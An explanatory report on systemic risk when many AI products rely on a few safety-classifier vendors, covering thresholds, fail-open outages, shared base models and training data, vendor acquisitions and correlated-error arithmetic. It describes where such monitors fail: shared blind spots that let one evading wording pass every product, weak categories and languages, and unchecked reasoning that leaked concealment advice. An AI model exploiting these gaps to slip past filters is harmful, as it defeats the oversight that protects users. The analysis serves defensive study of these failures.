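# Systemic risk from reliance on a few safety classifier vendors

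## What are safety classifiers, and what makes a failure systemic?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, response or other content as allowed or harmful, often with a score. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on large language models use safety classifiers to catch requests and answers that the language model handles badly. Researchers also call them guardrail models. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a new one, describes them as dedicated classifiers that check prompts and responses against a safety policy before or after generation.

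A company that runs such a product is a deployer, and whoever supplies the classifier is its vendor. Many deployers buy a classifier, call one through an API, or download one instead of training their own. Two deployers that use the same classifier get the same mistakes. How much that matters depends on where the classifier sits in the product, which mistakes it makes, and exactly what the deployers have in common.

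### One message through a product

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, gives the example of a user asking "How can I hide mace from airport security". AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Amazon's cloud platform handles such a message. The platform first runs parallel checks on the prompt, one for each kind of content the deployer has chosen to filter. If a check flags the prompt, the user gets a stock message written by the deployer, and the platform discards the language model's output. Otherwise, the platform checks the model's answer too. If a check flags the answer, the platform replaces it with the stock message or, for personal data, masks the sensitive part. An answer that passes reaches the user unchanged.

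In the mace example, the input check should block the request, but suppose it fails. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the case Wu and colleagues describe, the reasoning laid out ways to conceal the spray even though the final answer refused to help. A product that displays the reasoning but checks only the answer would still show the user those instructions. Reasoning was also the hardest of the three texts to judge, with 14 of the 18 guardrail models doing best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on reasoning.

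A classifier's scores can also arrive after users have seen the answer. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free classifier, scores for a streamed answer arrive only once the whole answer is complete, so a deployer that shows users the words as the model produces them will have shown them all by then.

Deployers don't have to block content that a classifier flags. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that only records what the filter detected, so that deployers can test a setting without disrupting customers. OpenAI suggests sending flagged content to a human reviewer or acting against the accounts that submit it, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. One reason for caution is that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. Two deployers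 with the same classifier may therefore respond differently to a flag. But when the classifier misses harmful content, neither gets a flag to act on, so misses carry over from the vendor to its customers more completely than blocks do.

### Three forms of supply

Some vendors run the classifier on their own servers. The deployer sends text over the network and gets a verdict back. OpenAI's service returns an overall yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the violence score counts as a violation. Because the vendor runs the model, the vendor can also change it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

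Such a service detects some categories of harmful text better than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of harmful from harmless text. Sexual content gets 0.95 and threatening harassment 0.64. These tests are old, dating from the model's release in September 2024. Because accuracy is uneven, everyone who relies on the service has the same weak categories.

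Other vendors publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the deployer runs a copy on its own machines. The copy doesn't change until the deployer replaces it, and it keeps working if the vendor's systems break down. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models of this kind, free for anyone to use and modify. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the written policy that the labellers followed, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the deployer's written policy as input along with the content. Two deployers can therefore use the same model to apply different rules, though they still share its weaknesses in interpreting policies and content. OpenAI found that the models can be slow and costly to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands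 of good examples can still perform better.

The third form is a filter built into a cloud or model platform. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how Azure, which rents out language models, runs prompts and answers through its own filter for every model it sells directly, except audio models. Deployers get this filter with the model, and only customers Microsoft has approved can switch it off entirely. In Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, an administrator turns on a screening service called Model Armor. The assistant then sends inputs and outputs through it and acts on the verdict. This screening doesn't cover custom agents that a customer has built, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*.

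These forms overlap more than you would guess from the product names. Azure's built-in filter runs on Azure AI Content Safety, which is also available as a separate service. A deployer on Azure that added Content Safety as a second check would probably get much the same results from both.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is harmful content that the classifier lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless content that it blocks. The miss rate is the share of harmful content that the classifier lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless content that it blocks. The example below depends on these rates having different denominators.

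Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is too high. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, put the rule formally. Content *y* with risk score *S(y)* passes if *S(y) ≤ τ*, where *τ* is the threshold, and otherwise the filter removes it. The two error rates follow:

- miss rate = P(*S(y) ≤ τ*, given that *y* is harmful)
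- false alarm rate = P(*S(y) > τ*, given that *y* is harmless)

Lowering *τ* blocks more borderline content, whether or not it is harmful, so any single classifier will have fewer misses but more false alarms. Kumar and colleagues propose that any attempt to reduce misses must also reduce usefulness or convenience. This seems too strong, because a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Classifiers differ a great deal in accuracy. On the prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, the F1 score, which falls when either kind of error grows, ranged from 40 out of 100 for the first version of Meta's Llama Guard to 91 for the larger version of PolyGuard.

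Vendors offer the threshold under various names. Azure grades content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and Microsoft sets the default to block medium and high. Amazon calls the setting "filter strength", and a higher strength means a lower threshold. At HIGH strength, the filter blocks even content classified as harmful with LOW confidence. Every deployer that keeps the default accepts the vendor's judgement of how many false alarms to tolerate in order to catch harmful content.

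That trade-off depends heavily on the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful. Suppose a product handles 1 million messages and 0.1% of them are harmful. The classifier misses 5% of the harmful messages and blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 (misses) | 950 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 979,020 | 19,980 (false alarms) | 999,000 |

The classifier blocks 20,930 messages, of which only 950, about 4.5%, are harmful. These figures are invented, but the pattern is hard to avoid when harm is rare, because 2% of the many harmless messages is more than 95% of the few harmful ones. For half of the blocked messages to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. If the deployer lowers the threshold so that the miss rate drops to 2% and the false alarm rate rises to 5%, the classifier blocks 30 more harmful messages and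 29,970 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmful messages concern nerve agents, but not if they contain mild insults.

A classifier's misses also tend to cluster in particular kinds of content. External classifiers work from a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples, and *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that their coverage can be incomplete for nuanced harm and multilingual content. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, and cautions that quality may vary in others. A blind spot is a kind of content where a classifier's miss rate is far above its average, and the average doesn't show where the blind spots are.

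### When the classifier does not answer

Sometimes a classifier returns no verdict because the service is down or too slow. A product fails open if it then lets content through unchecked, and fails closed if it blocks the content.

Azure's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response still carries the usual success code, plus an error note that the deployer's software has to look for. Google lets the administrator choose. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* describes one mode that lets everything through during a failure and another that blocks everything, including legitimate requests. A deployer that sets neither mode through the programming interface gets the one that blocks. OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores, and the deployer's own code determines what happens next.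 Code that checks only for a flag would find none and continue, so the product would fail open even though nobody chose that behavior.

In the example above, an outage that lasted for the whole million messages would let 1,000 harmful messages through instead of 50 if the product failed open. If it failed closed, it would block 999,000 harmless messages instead of 19,980.

### Systemic risk and monoculture

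If 100 deployers each use their own classifier, and each classifier breaks down on one day in 100 at unrelated times, then on an average day one deployer has no working classifier. All 100 will almost never lack one on the same day. If the deployers instead share a single classifier that breaks down equally often, they all lack a working classifier on the same one day in 100. The average number of deployers affected per day is the same in both cases, and so is each deployer's own failure record. A deployer therefore can't tell from its own logs which case it is in, and the difference shows only when someone looks at all the deployers together.

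Similarly, if the 100 classifiers share a blind spot, a wording that gets past one gets past all of them. If their blind spots are unrelated, someone who finds such a wording has got into only one product and must start again on the next. Shared errors also affect harmless users. Someone whose medical question sets off a false alarm in one product can usually ask another, but this won't help if both products run the same classifier at the same threshold.

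Systemic risk is the risk that many deployers fail at the same time or on the same inputs because of something they share. This definition is narrower than the one in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which calls a failure systemic when every decision-maker fails the same individual, for instance when every employer rejects the same applicant. The paper notes that this can happen without a shared algorithm, since hiring managers may share a prejudice. Similarly, 100 classifiers built independently might all miss a message in a slang that none of their makers had ever seen. Error correlation measures how much more often two classifiers err on the same input than their separate error rates would predict. A high correlation can mean that the classifiers share a component, or only that some inputs are hard for every classifier. Adding vendors would help with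 shared components but do little about hard inputs.

The shared condition is usually called monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the term to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where growing a single crop leaves everyone exposed to the same shock. The paper also shows that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock. For safety classifiers, the simplest case is many deployers using one classifier.

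A weaker kind is harder to see from outside. Bommasani and colleagues widen the definition to cover systems built in similar ways, for example with shared training data or a shared base model, the general-purpose model that a developer adapts for a particular job. Many safety classifiers are similar in this way. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Aegis-Guard's developers made both its strict and permissive variants by training Llama Guard further on new data. Wu and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and Nvidia's NemotronGuard as descendants of the same Llama 3.1 model. They also list one public dataset, HH-RLHF, among the training data of both Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. WildGuard, another downloadable classifier, is instead based on a model from the French company Mistral.

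Early evidence on whether shared components lead to shared errors was mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a base model did not always have that effect, and much depended on how developers adapted it. Those experiments predate the guardrail models named here, so shared data or a shared base model is only a reason to suspect that these models make the same errors. Models developed separately may also fail in similar ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that diverse models are achievable in theory, but that standard training often fails to produce them unless developers deliberately intervene.

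### Two kinds of diversity

Diversity within a deployment means that one deployer checks the same content with two or more different classifiers. Diversity across the market means that different deployers use different classifiers, though each may use only one. People who call for "more diversity" in safety tools can mean either, and one can exist without the other.

If the 100 deployers were spread evenly over ten classifiers of equal quality, an outage at one would hit ten products instead of 100, and a wording that gets past one classifier would work in ten products. But each message would still be checked by only one classifier, so the average product would miss as much harm as before. An attacker who does not care which product to use could also try all ten classifiers and would need only one to fail.

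All 100 deployers could instead run the same two classifiers and block whatever either one flags. A harmful message would then get through only if both classifiers missed it, so every product would be safer as long as the two make different mistakes. Every product would also block the harmless messages that either classifier wrongly flags. If one vendor had an outage, the other classifier would still work. But the market would still be a monoculture, because a harmful message that both classifiers miss would get through in all 100 products.

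The gain from a second classifier also depends on how the deployer connects it to the first. For areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag content in the area, and a slower reasoning model then reviews the flagged content. The reviewer can correct the first stage's false alarms but cannot catch content that the first stage misses, so OpenAI sets the small classifiers to miss as little as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. The two stages use different classifiers, but OpenAI makes both.

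## How few suppliers does the industry depend on?

It is hard to tell how many safety classifiers the industry depends on. Deployers in late 2026 can choose from dozens, and new ones appear every few months, but no public source appears to give the share of AI traffic that each one checks. Classifiers with different names also often share a base model or training data.

### Who supplies classifiers

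Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell safety filters with their cloud services, and Amazon's and Google's filters also work with models hosted elsewhere. OpenAI offers its moderation service for free. Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry web traffic for other companies, sell filters that inspect messages on their way to a customer's AI product.

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory last updated on November 20, 2026, lists 17 tools, including all of these except OpenAI's. The directory focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, but many of the tools also screen for harmful content. Large technology companies developed eight of the 17 themselves, and six come from startups that other companies have since bought. The remaining three are Lasso Security, NeuralTrust and Vigil, and Vigil's code last changed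 in January 2024. This count understates the number of independent vendors because the directory omits some, such as HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September 2026, according to Arghire's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (2026).

Downloadable classifiers come mostly from companies that also make general-purpose models. The 18 models that Wu and colleagues tested belong to nine product lines:

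| Classifier | Maker | Base model family | Releases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama | 2023–2025 |
| NemotronGuard | Nvidia | Llama | 2025 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma | 2024 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral | 2024 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | 2025 |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute | Qwen | 2025 |
| Octopus | Alibaba | Qwen | 2026 |
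| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen | 2025 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen | 2026 |

Other safety classifiers include IBM's Granite Guardian and ServiceNow's AprielGuard, which *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes while introducing a family of its own. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces another model and compares it with ten others, including a classifier that Nvidia released in 2026.

Several of these makers are clearly still active. Nvidia and Alibaba both have 2026 releases, and OpenAI commits on its download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, to working on future versions with a community of safety practitioners. WildGuard and the ShieldGemma models in the table date from 2024. They still run but may be becoming outdated. WildGuard's F1 score is 86 on prompts but only 60 on written-out reasoning, which became common in language models after WildGuard's release.

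Some large companies make filters for their own use. OpenAI's two-stage system for biology and self-harm is one, and Roblox, the games platform, describes another in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Roblox has also released its model for download, but filters that companies keep to themselves appear in neither the directory nor Wu and colleagues' test, so a count of available products omits them. These private filters may check a large share of all messages, since the most popular chatbots belong to companies that can easily afford to build their own. But if a lab also applies its filter to every business that rents its models, the lab is another shared vendor for those businesses.

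### Did the purchases remove any classifiers?

Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of the startups that sell filters. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight AI security purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion. The table below covers the main purchases of companies with a filter, including later ones. Most prices come from Forrester, and some dates come from the Security Careers Help blog's *The Great AI Security Gold Rush*.

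| Announced | Company | Buyer | Reported price | What became of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Cisco | about $500 million | Part of Cisco's security cloud |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million | Free LLM Guard toolkit abandoned |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | SentinelOne | about $250 million | Part of SentinelOne's platform |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | F5 | $180 million | On sale as F5 AI Guardrails |
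| September 2025 | Lakera | Check Point | about $300 million | On sale as Check Point AI Guardrails |
| September 2025 | Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260 million | Still listed; CrowdStrike planned to merge it into its Falcon platform |
| August 2026 | Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | – | Intended for Anaconda's platform |
| September 2026 | Guardrails AI | Harvey | – | Still listed, partly open source |
| November 2026 | Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | $495 million, with a second startup | Deal only just announced |

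The parties or their lawyers have confirmed some of these deals. Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, and Orrick, the law firm that advised Protect AI, published *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025).

Most of the acquired classifiers stayed on the market, some under new names. The exception is LLM Guard, a free toolkit with 15 checks for prompts and 20 for responses. Its last release came out in May 2025, a month after Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy the toolkit's maker, and the project formally closed in July 2026. The timing suggests that the acquisition and the end of releases were connected, but doesn't prove it. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a page updated in October 2026, advises new users to choose NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI instead. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, had bought Guardrails AI in September 2026.

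CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler AI could cause a second loss. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fiddler has its own models, called Centor, which filter malicious prompts and harmful output. CrowdStrike already owns Pangea's filter, so it will have two products for much the same job and a reason to keep only one. Pangea's and Lakera's filters also blocked many of the same threats, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025), but rival companies bought them on the same day.

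An acquisition can also increase concentration without reducing the number of classifiers. A startup's classifier may have few customers until a large security company buys the startup and adds the classifier to a product that thousands of businesses already use. Far more deployers then rely on the same classifier.

### The same parts under different names

Of the nine product lines in Wu and colleagues' test, four have a Qwen model as their base and two have a Llama model. Qwen is Alibaba's family of general-purpose models, but other developers also build on it, including the American researchers who made PolyGuard. Superagent, a vendor that offers its classifier both through an API and as a download, states in *Open weight models* that all three sizes of the classifier are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3. Wu and colleagues also found that classifiers from the Qwen family generally detected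 harm better than others of similar size. If that holds, developers who want the best available base all have a reason to choose Qwen.

Training data is shared even more widely. The Allen Institute published WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 labelled examples, along with WildGuard. PolyGuard's makers built on it to produce 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. ServiceNow used it for AprielGuard, and Stepanov and Smechov used part of it for Opir. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained one version of its classifier on WildGuardMix and another on Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia dataset, with Llama 3.1 as the base for both. So PolyGuard and AprielGuard, which have different makers, share a source of examples with each other and with WildGuard.

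A longer chain runs through Meta and Nvidia. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2, and Nvidia built its Aegis classifiers from Llama Guard. Nvidia then published the larger Aegis 2.0 dataset with a new classifier, and Opir's training data includes part of that dataset. A deployer comparing Opir with Nvidia's classifier would see two unrelated companies and two quite different designs, and would have to read the technical papers to find the overlap.

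Some classifiers are trained on another classifier's verdicts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains small models to imitate Llama Guard 3, using examples from WildGuardMix. A deployer that added one of these models as a second check on Llama Guard 3 would be comparing it with a model trained to imitate it. General-purpose models can also supply training labels. GPT-4 labelled some of the training data for MD-Judge, another open classifier, according to *ExpGuard*.

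The number of brands overstates the variety among classifiers, although classifiers built on the same underlying model don't necessarily make the same mistakes. For many commercial services, outsiders can't tell what the underlying model is. Cankurt, for example, lists Lakera's detector only as a proprietary model.

Classifiers from different vendors can also share a host. Nvidia's online catalogue offers safety models from Nvidia, Meta and Hive, a moderation company. If a deployer ran two of them on Nvidia's servers, an outage there would stop both.

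### What a concentration index would need to count

The available usage figures are incomplete. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, showed about 132,000 downloads of the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard combined by April 2026. PromptLayer's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists 31,000 downloads of the larger size from another site, Hugging Face. These figures can't be used to calculate market share. One download may serve a student's laptop or a product with millions of users, and an automated test may download the same model every night. Download counts also leave out classifiers used through cloud services.

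Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, *H*, the sum of the squared market shares. If *n* suppliers have equal shares, *H* is 1/*n*, so 1/*H* can be read as an effective number of suppliers. Wu and colleagues' nine product lines show how much depends on the unit. With equal shares, *H* is 1/9 and the effective number is nine. Grouped by base family, the shares become 4/9 for Qwen, 2/9 for Llama and 1/9 for each of the other three. Then:

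*H* = (4² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 9² = 23/81

Grouping classifiers by base model instead of brand lowers the effective number of suppliers from nine to about 3.5, or to 5.4 if Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 count as separate bases. None of these figures is an estimate for the real market, where shares are certainly unequal.

The right unit for measuring supplier concentration depends on the type of failure. For outages, an index should count hosts and services. For harmful wordings that get past classifiers, it should count the classifiers, along with their base models and training data. For decisions such as a price rise or a policy change, it should count owners.

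Shares should also be measured by messages, or better still by harmful messages, rather than by customers alone. Suppose nine small deployers share a classifier and a tenth deployer uses its own. The shared classifier has 90% of the customers, but if the tenth deployer handles 90 times as many messages as each of the others, the shared classifier checks only about 9% of the traffic. The total therefore has to include products that use in-house filters and products that run no filter. Few outsiders know vendors' volumes, so a usable index would probably need the vendors' cooperation.

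### Why deployers might spread out

Deployers can get a classifier for free, which is the best argument against the premise that a few vendors dominate. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, includes a long table of open safety filters. Deployers can also prompt a general-purpose model to act as a classifier, as the testers did with two models for Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with Nvidia.

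Running a free model costs money. The distillation paper notes that current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and can take seconds to answer on an ordinary processor, so deployers normally need a graphics chip. That cost is falling. Opir's smallest versions have under 100 million parameters, and the fastest typically answers in less than 10 milliseconds in its makers' tests.

New companies keep entering the business too. Lasso Security announced $30 million in funding in early September 2026. In the same week, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) described a startup that checks the plugins and other tools that AI agents use. Investors evidently don't think the incumbents have won, although AIR's product is more an adjacent tool than a substitute for safety classifiers.

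Switching classifiers is fairly easy as far as the code goes. Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source AI tools, publishes a library that runs different classifiers through a common interface. Nvidia's free NeMo Guardrails toolkit accepts filters from other companies, including one described in Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails*.

The policy built on the classifier is harder to move to a new vendor. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* warns that this classifier returns no score through the library, so a deployer that had spent months adjusting a threshold for another classifier would have none to adjust after switching. Vendors also categorize harm differently, so the deployer has to match a rule such as "send self-harm to a human reviewer" to the new vendor's labels and test it again.

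The alternatives also aren't equally good at every job. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier, tested 19 guardrails against rules drawn from more than 150 policy documents. On cybersecurity, the larger Granite Guardian scored an F1 of 88, Amazon's filter 80, OpenAI's newer moderation model 59 and Azure's filter 3. Most of this test, however, falls outside the four kinds of harm that Azure's text filter targets. A deployer that needs to catch cyberattacks has fewer real alternatives than the number of products suggests.

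### What pushes deployers toward the same vendor

Attack data is one reason to expect concentration. A vendor that checks messages for many customers sees more attacks, can train on them, and may then attract more customers with a better classifier. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* reports that Lakera's Gandalf system had generated more than 80 million attack patterns before the company's sale. This advantage belongs mainly to vendors that run the classifier themselves, because the publisher of a downloadable model doesn't normally see what its users check.

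It isn't clear how much extra training data helps. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard have the same 8-billion-parameter base, but YuFeng-XGuard trained on 2.8 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. In Wu and colleagues' test, YuFeng-XGuard scored 84 to Qwen3Guard's 76 on reasoning and 86 to 84 on final answers, and both scored 88 on prompts. Wu and colleagues warn that differences in data quality or training could explain the gap. WildGuard, which trained on fewer than 90,000 examples, scored 86 on prompts. On the evidence so far, a small vendor with good public data can get close to the leaders on ordinary prompts but may fall behind on harder material. New attacks could matter more than these scores reflect, since a fixed benchmark can't measure how quickly a vendor responds to them.

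Bundling probably has a stronger effect. Azure customers, for example, get its built-in filter unless they take steps to use a different one. Security companies are moving the same way. Fortinet announced in October 2026 that its existing firewall customers could get its AI filter as a cloud service. Forrester presents this as good news for security chiefs, who won't need to "stitch together point solutions". That may well be right for one company, because a filter that comes with an existing contract saves a purchase, an integration and a security review. But each company that reasons this way ends up with the filter of a large supplier it already uses. The result would be several big clusters of deployers, one around each cloud or security platform, rather than a monopoly.

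Compliance requirements may reinforce the habit. F5 advertises "day-1 compliance" guardrails for personal data, payment cards, health records and the EU's AI Act. Anaconda, whose platform companies use to develop AI software, bought Enkrypt AI partly for its governance and compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). A manager who has to satisfy an auditor will find it easier to defend a well-known product that comes with compliance paperwork than a free model that might catch more. Large vendors can also spread the cost of that paperwork over more customers. These examples show how vendors sell, but it is still unknown how many deployers choose a classifier for compliance reasons.

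## When does sharing a classifier make the total harm worse?

Whether sharing a classifier increases total harm depends on how much the available classifiers' mistakes overlap and on what people do after one service lets them through or turns them away. A few lines of arithmetic can show both effects in small cases.

### Two classifiers on one message

Suppose a deployer blocks a message if either of two classifiers flags it, so that a harmful message gets through only if both miss it. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates. If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be *p*₁*p*₂. The covariance of the misses is the amount by which the true joint rate exceeds that product. The error correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1−*p*₂)). Rearranging gives:

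joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same formula for pairs of language models that both accept a false claim. For harmless messages it gives the share that both classifiers wrongly flag. The share that at least one of them flags is then the sum of the two false alarm rates minus that joint share. If each classifier misses 5% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the results are:

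| | Harmful messages that get through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5% | 2% |
| Two classifiers, *ρ* = 0 | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Two classifiers, *ρ* = 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Two classifiers, *ρ* = 1 | 5% | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves nearly seven times as many misses as independence would. That figure is realistic, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured between language models judging factual claims. Correlated false alarms, however, reduce the harm a second classifier adds, because the first has already blocked many of the same harmless messages.

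In the earlier example of a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, adding a second classifier at *ρ* = 0.3 would cut the misses from 50 to about 17 and raise the false alarms from 19,980 to about 33,700. Lowering the single classifier's threshold instead caught 30 more harmful messages and blocked 29,970 more harmless ones. The second classifier therefore catches slightly more harmful messages and adds less than half as many false alarms. These figures are invented, but a deployer should make the same comparison with its own before paying for a second classifier, because lowering a threshold is free.

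The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because any message that both classifiers miss is one that the better classifier misses. Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. The joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent but could be as high as 5%, a tenfold difference with no change in either model's accuracy. At that upper limit, *ρ* is only about 0.69, because two events with different frequencies can't be perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.69 can therefore mean that the weaker classifier catches nothing that the better one misses. This is why Gorbett and colleagues also report *ρ* as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow.

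The formula also shows when a less similar second classifier is worth using. If a deployer's classifier misses 5%, pairing it with another that misses 5%, at *ρ* = 0.3, gives a joint miss rate of 1.7%. A second classifier that misses 10% but has a correlation of only 0.1 would lower the joint rate to about 1.2%. If the less similar classifier missed 20%, the joint rate would be 1.9%, and the more similar one would be the better choice.

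### Why separately built classifiers fail together

Hard inputs alone can make separately built systems fail together. Engineers worked out the theory behind this in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of their outputs. They expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs:

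mean joint failure = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If programs failed independently, the probability of two failing together would be only the squared mean. Because a variance is never negative, two randomly chosen programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and they match it only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall. But they land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, because they share the condition.

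The same effect can be much larger for safety classifiers. Suppose 90% of harmful messages are easy, and a typical classifier misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it misses 41% of those. The average miss rate is 5%. Two classifiers built independently would both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of harmful messages. This matches the table above because the variance in difficulty produces an error correlation of 0.3. A correlation of this size therefore doesn't prove that two classifiers share a component.

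With three classifiers, the joint miss rate in this example falls to 0.7%, but it would be about 0.01% if their misses were independent. Nearly all the remaining misses are hard messages, and each further classifier catches only 59% of those.

Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap for an assumed range of difficulties. Five programs voting together cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence model predicted more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs instead of the five expected under independence. They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse if some inputs cause more than half of the programs that teams might write to fail. A deployer that uses a majority vote of several classifiers runs the same risk. Blocking an input whenever any classifier flags it avoids this risk but causes more false alarms.

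In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a trusted reference program.

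Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. Drawing programs from two universities did not prevent shared failures. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both.

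About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. They concluded that N-version programming could be less reliable than the independence model predicts, not that it was useless.

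Supporters of the method attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The main finding has since held up in a close replication. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the required smallest circle that contains them.

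Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. Most of this gain came from outvoting a few unusually bad programs, the worst of which failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, so at the 95th percentile, where that mistake dominates, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

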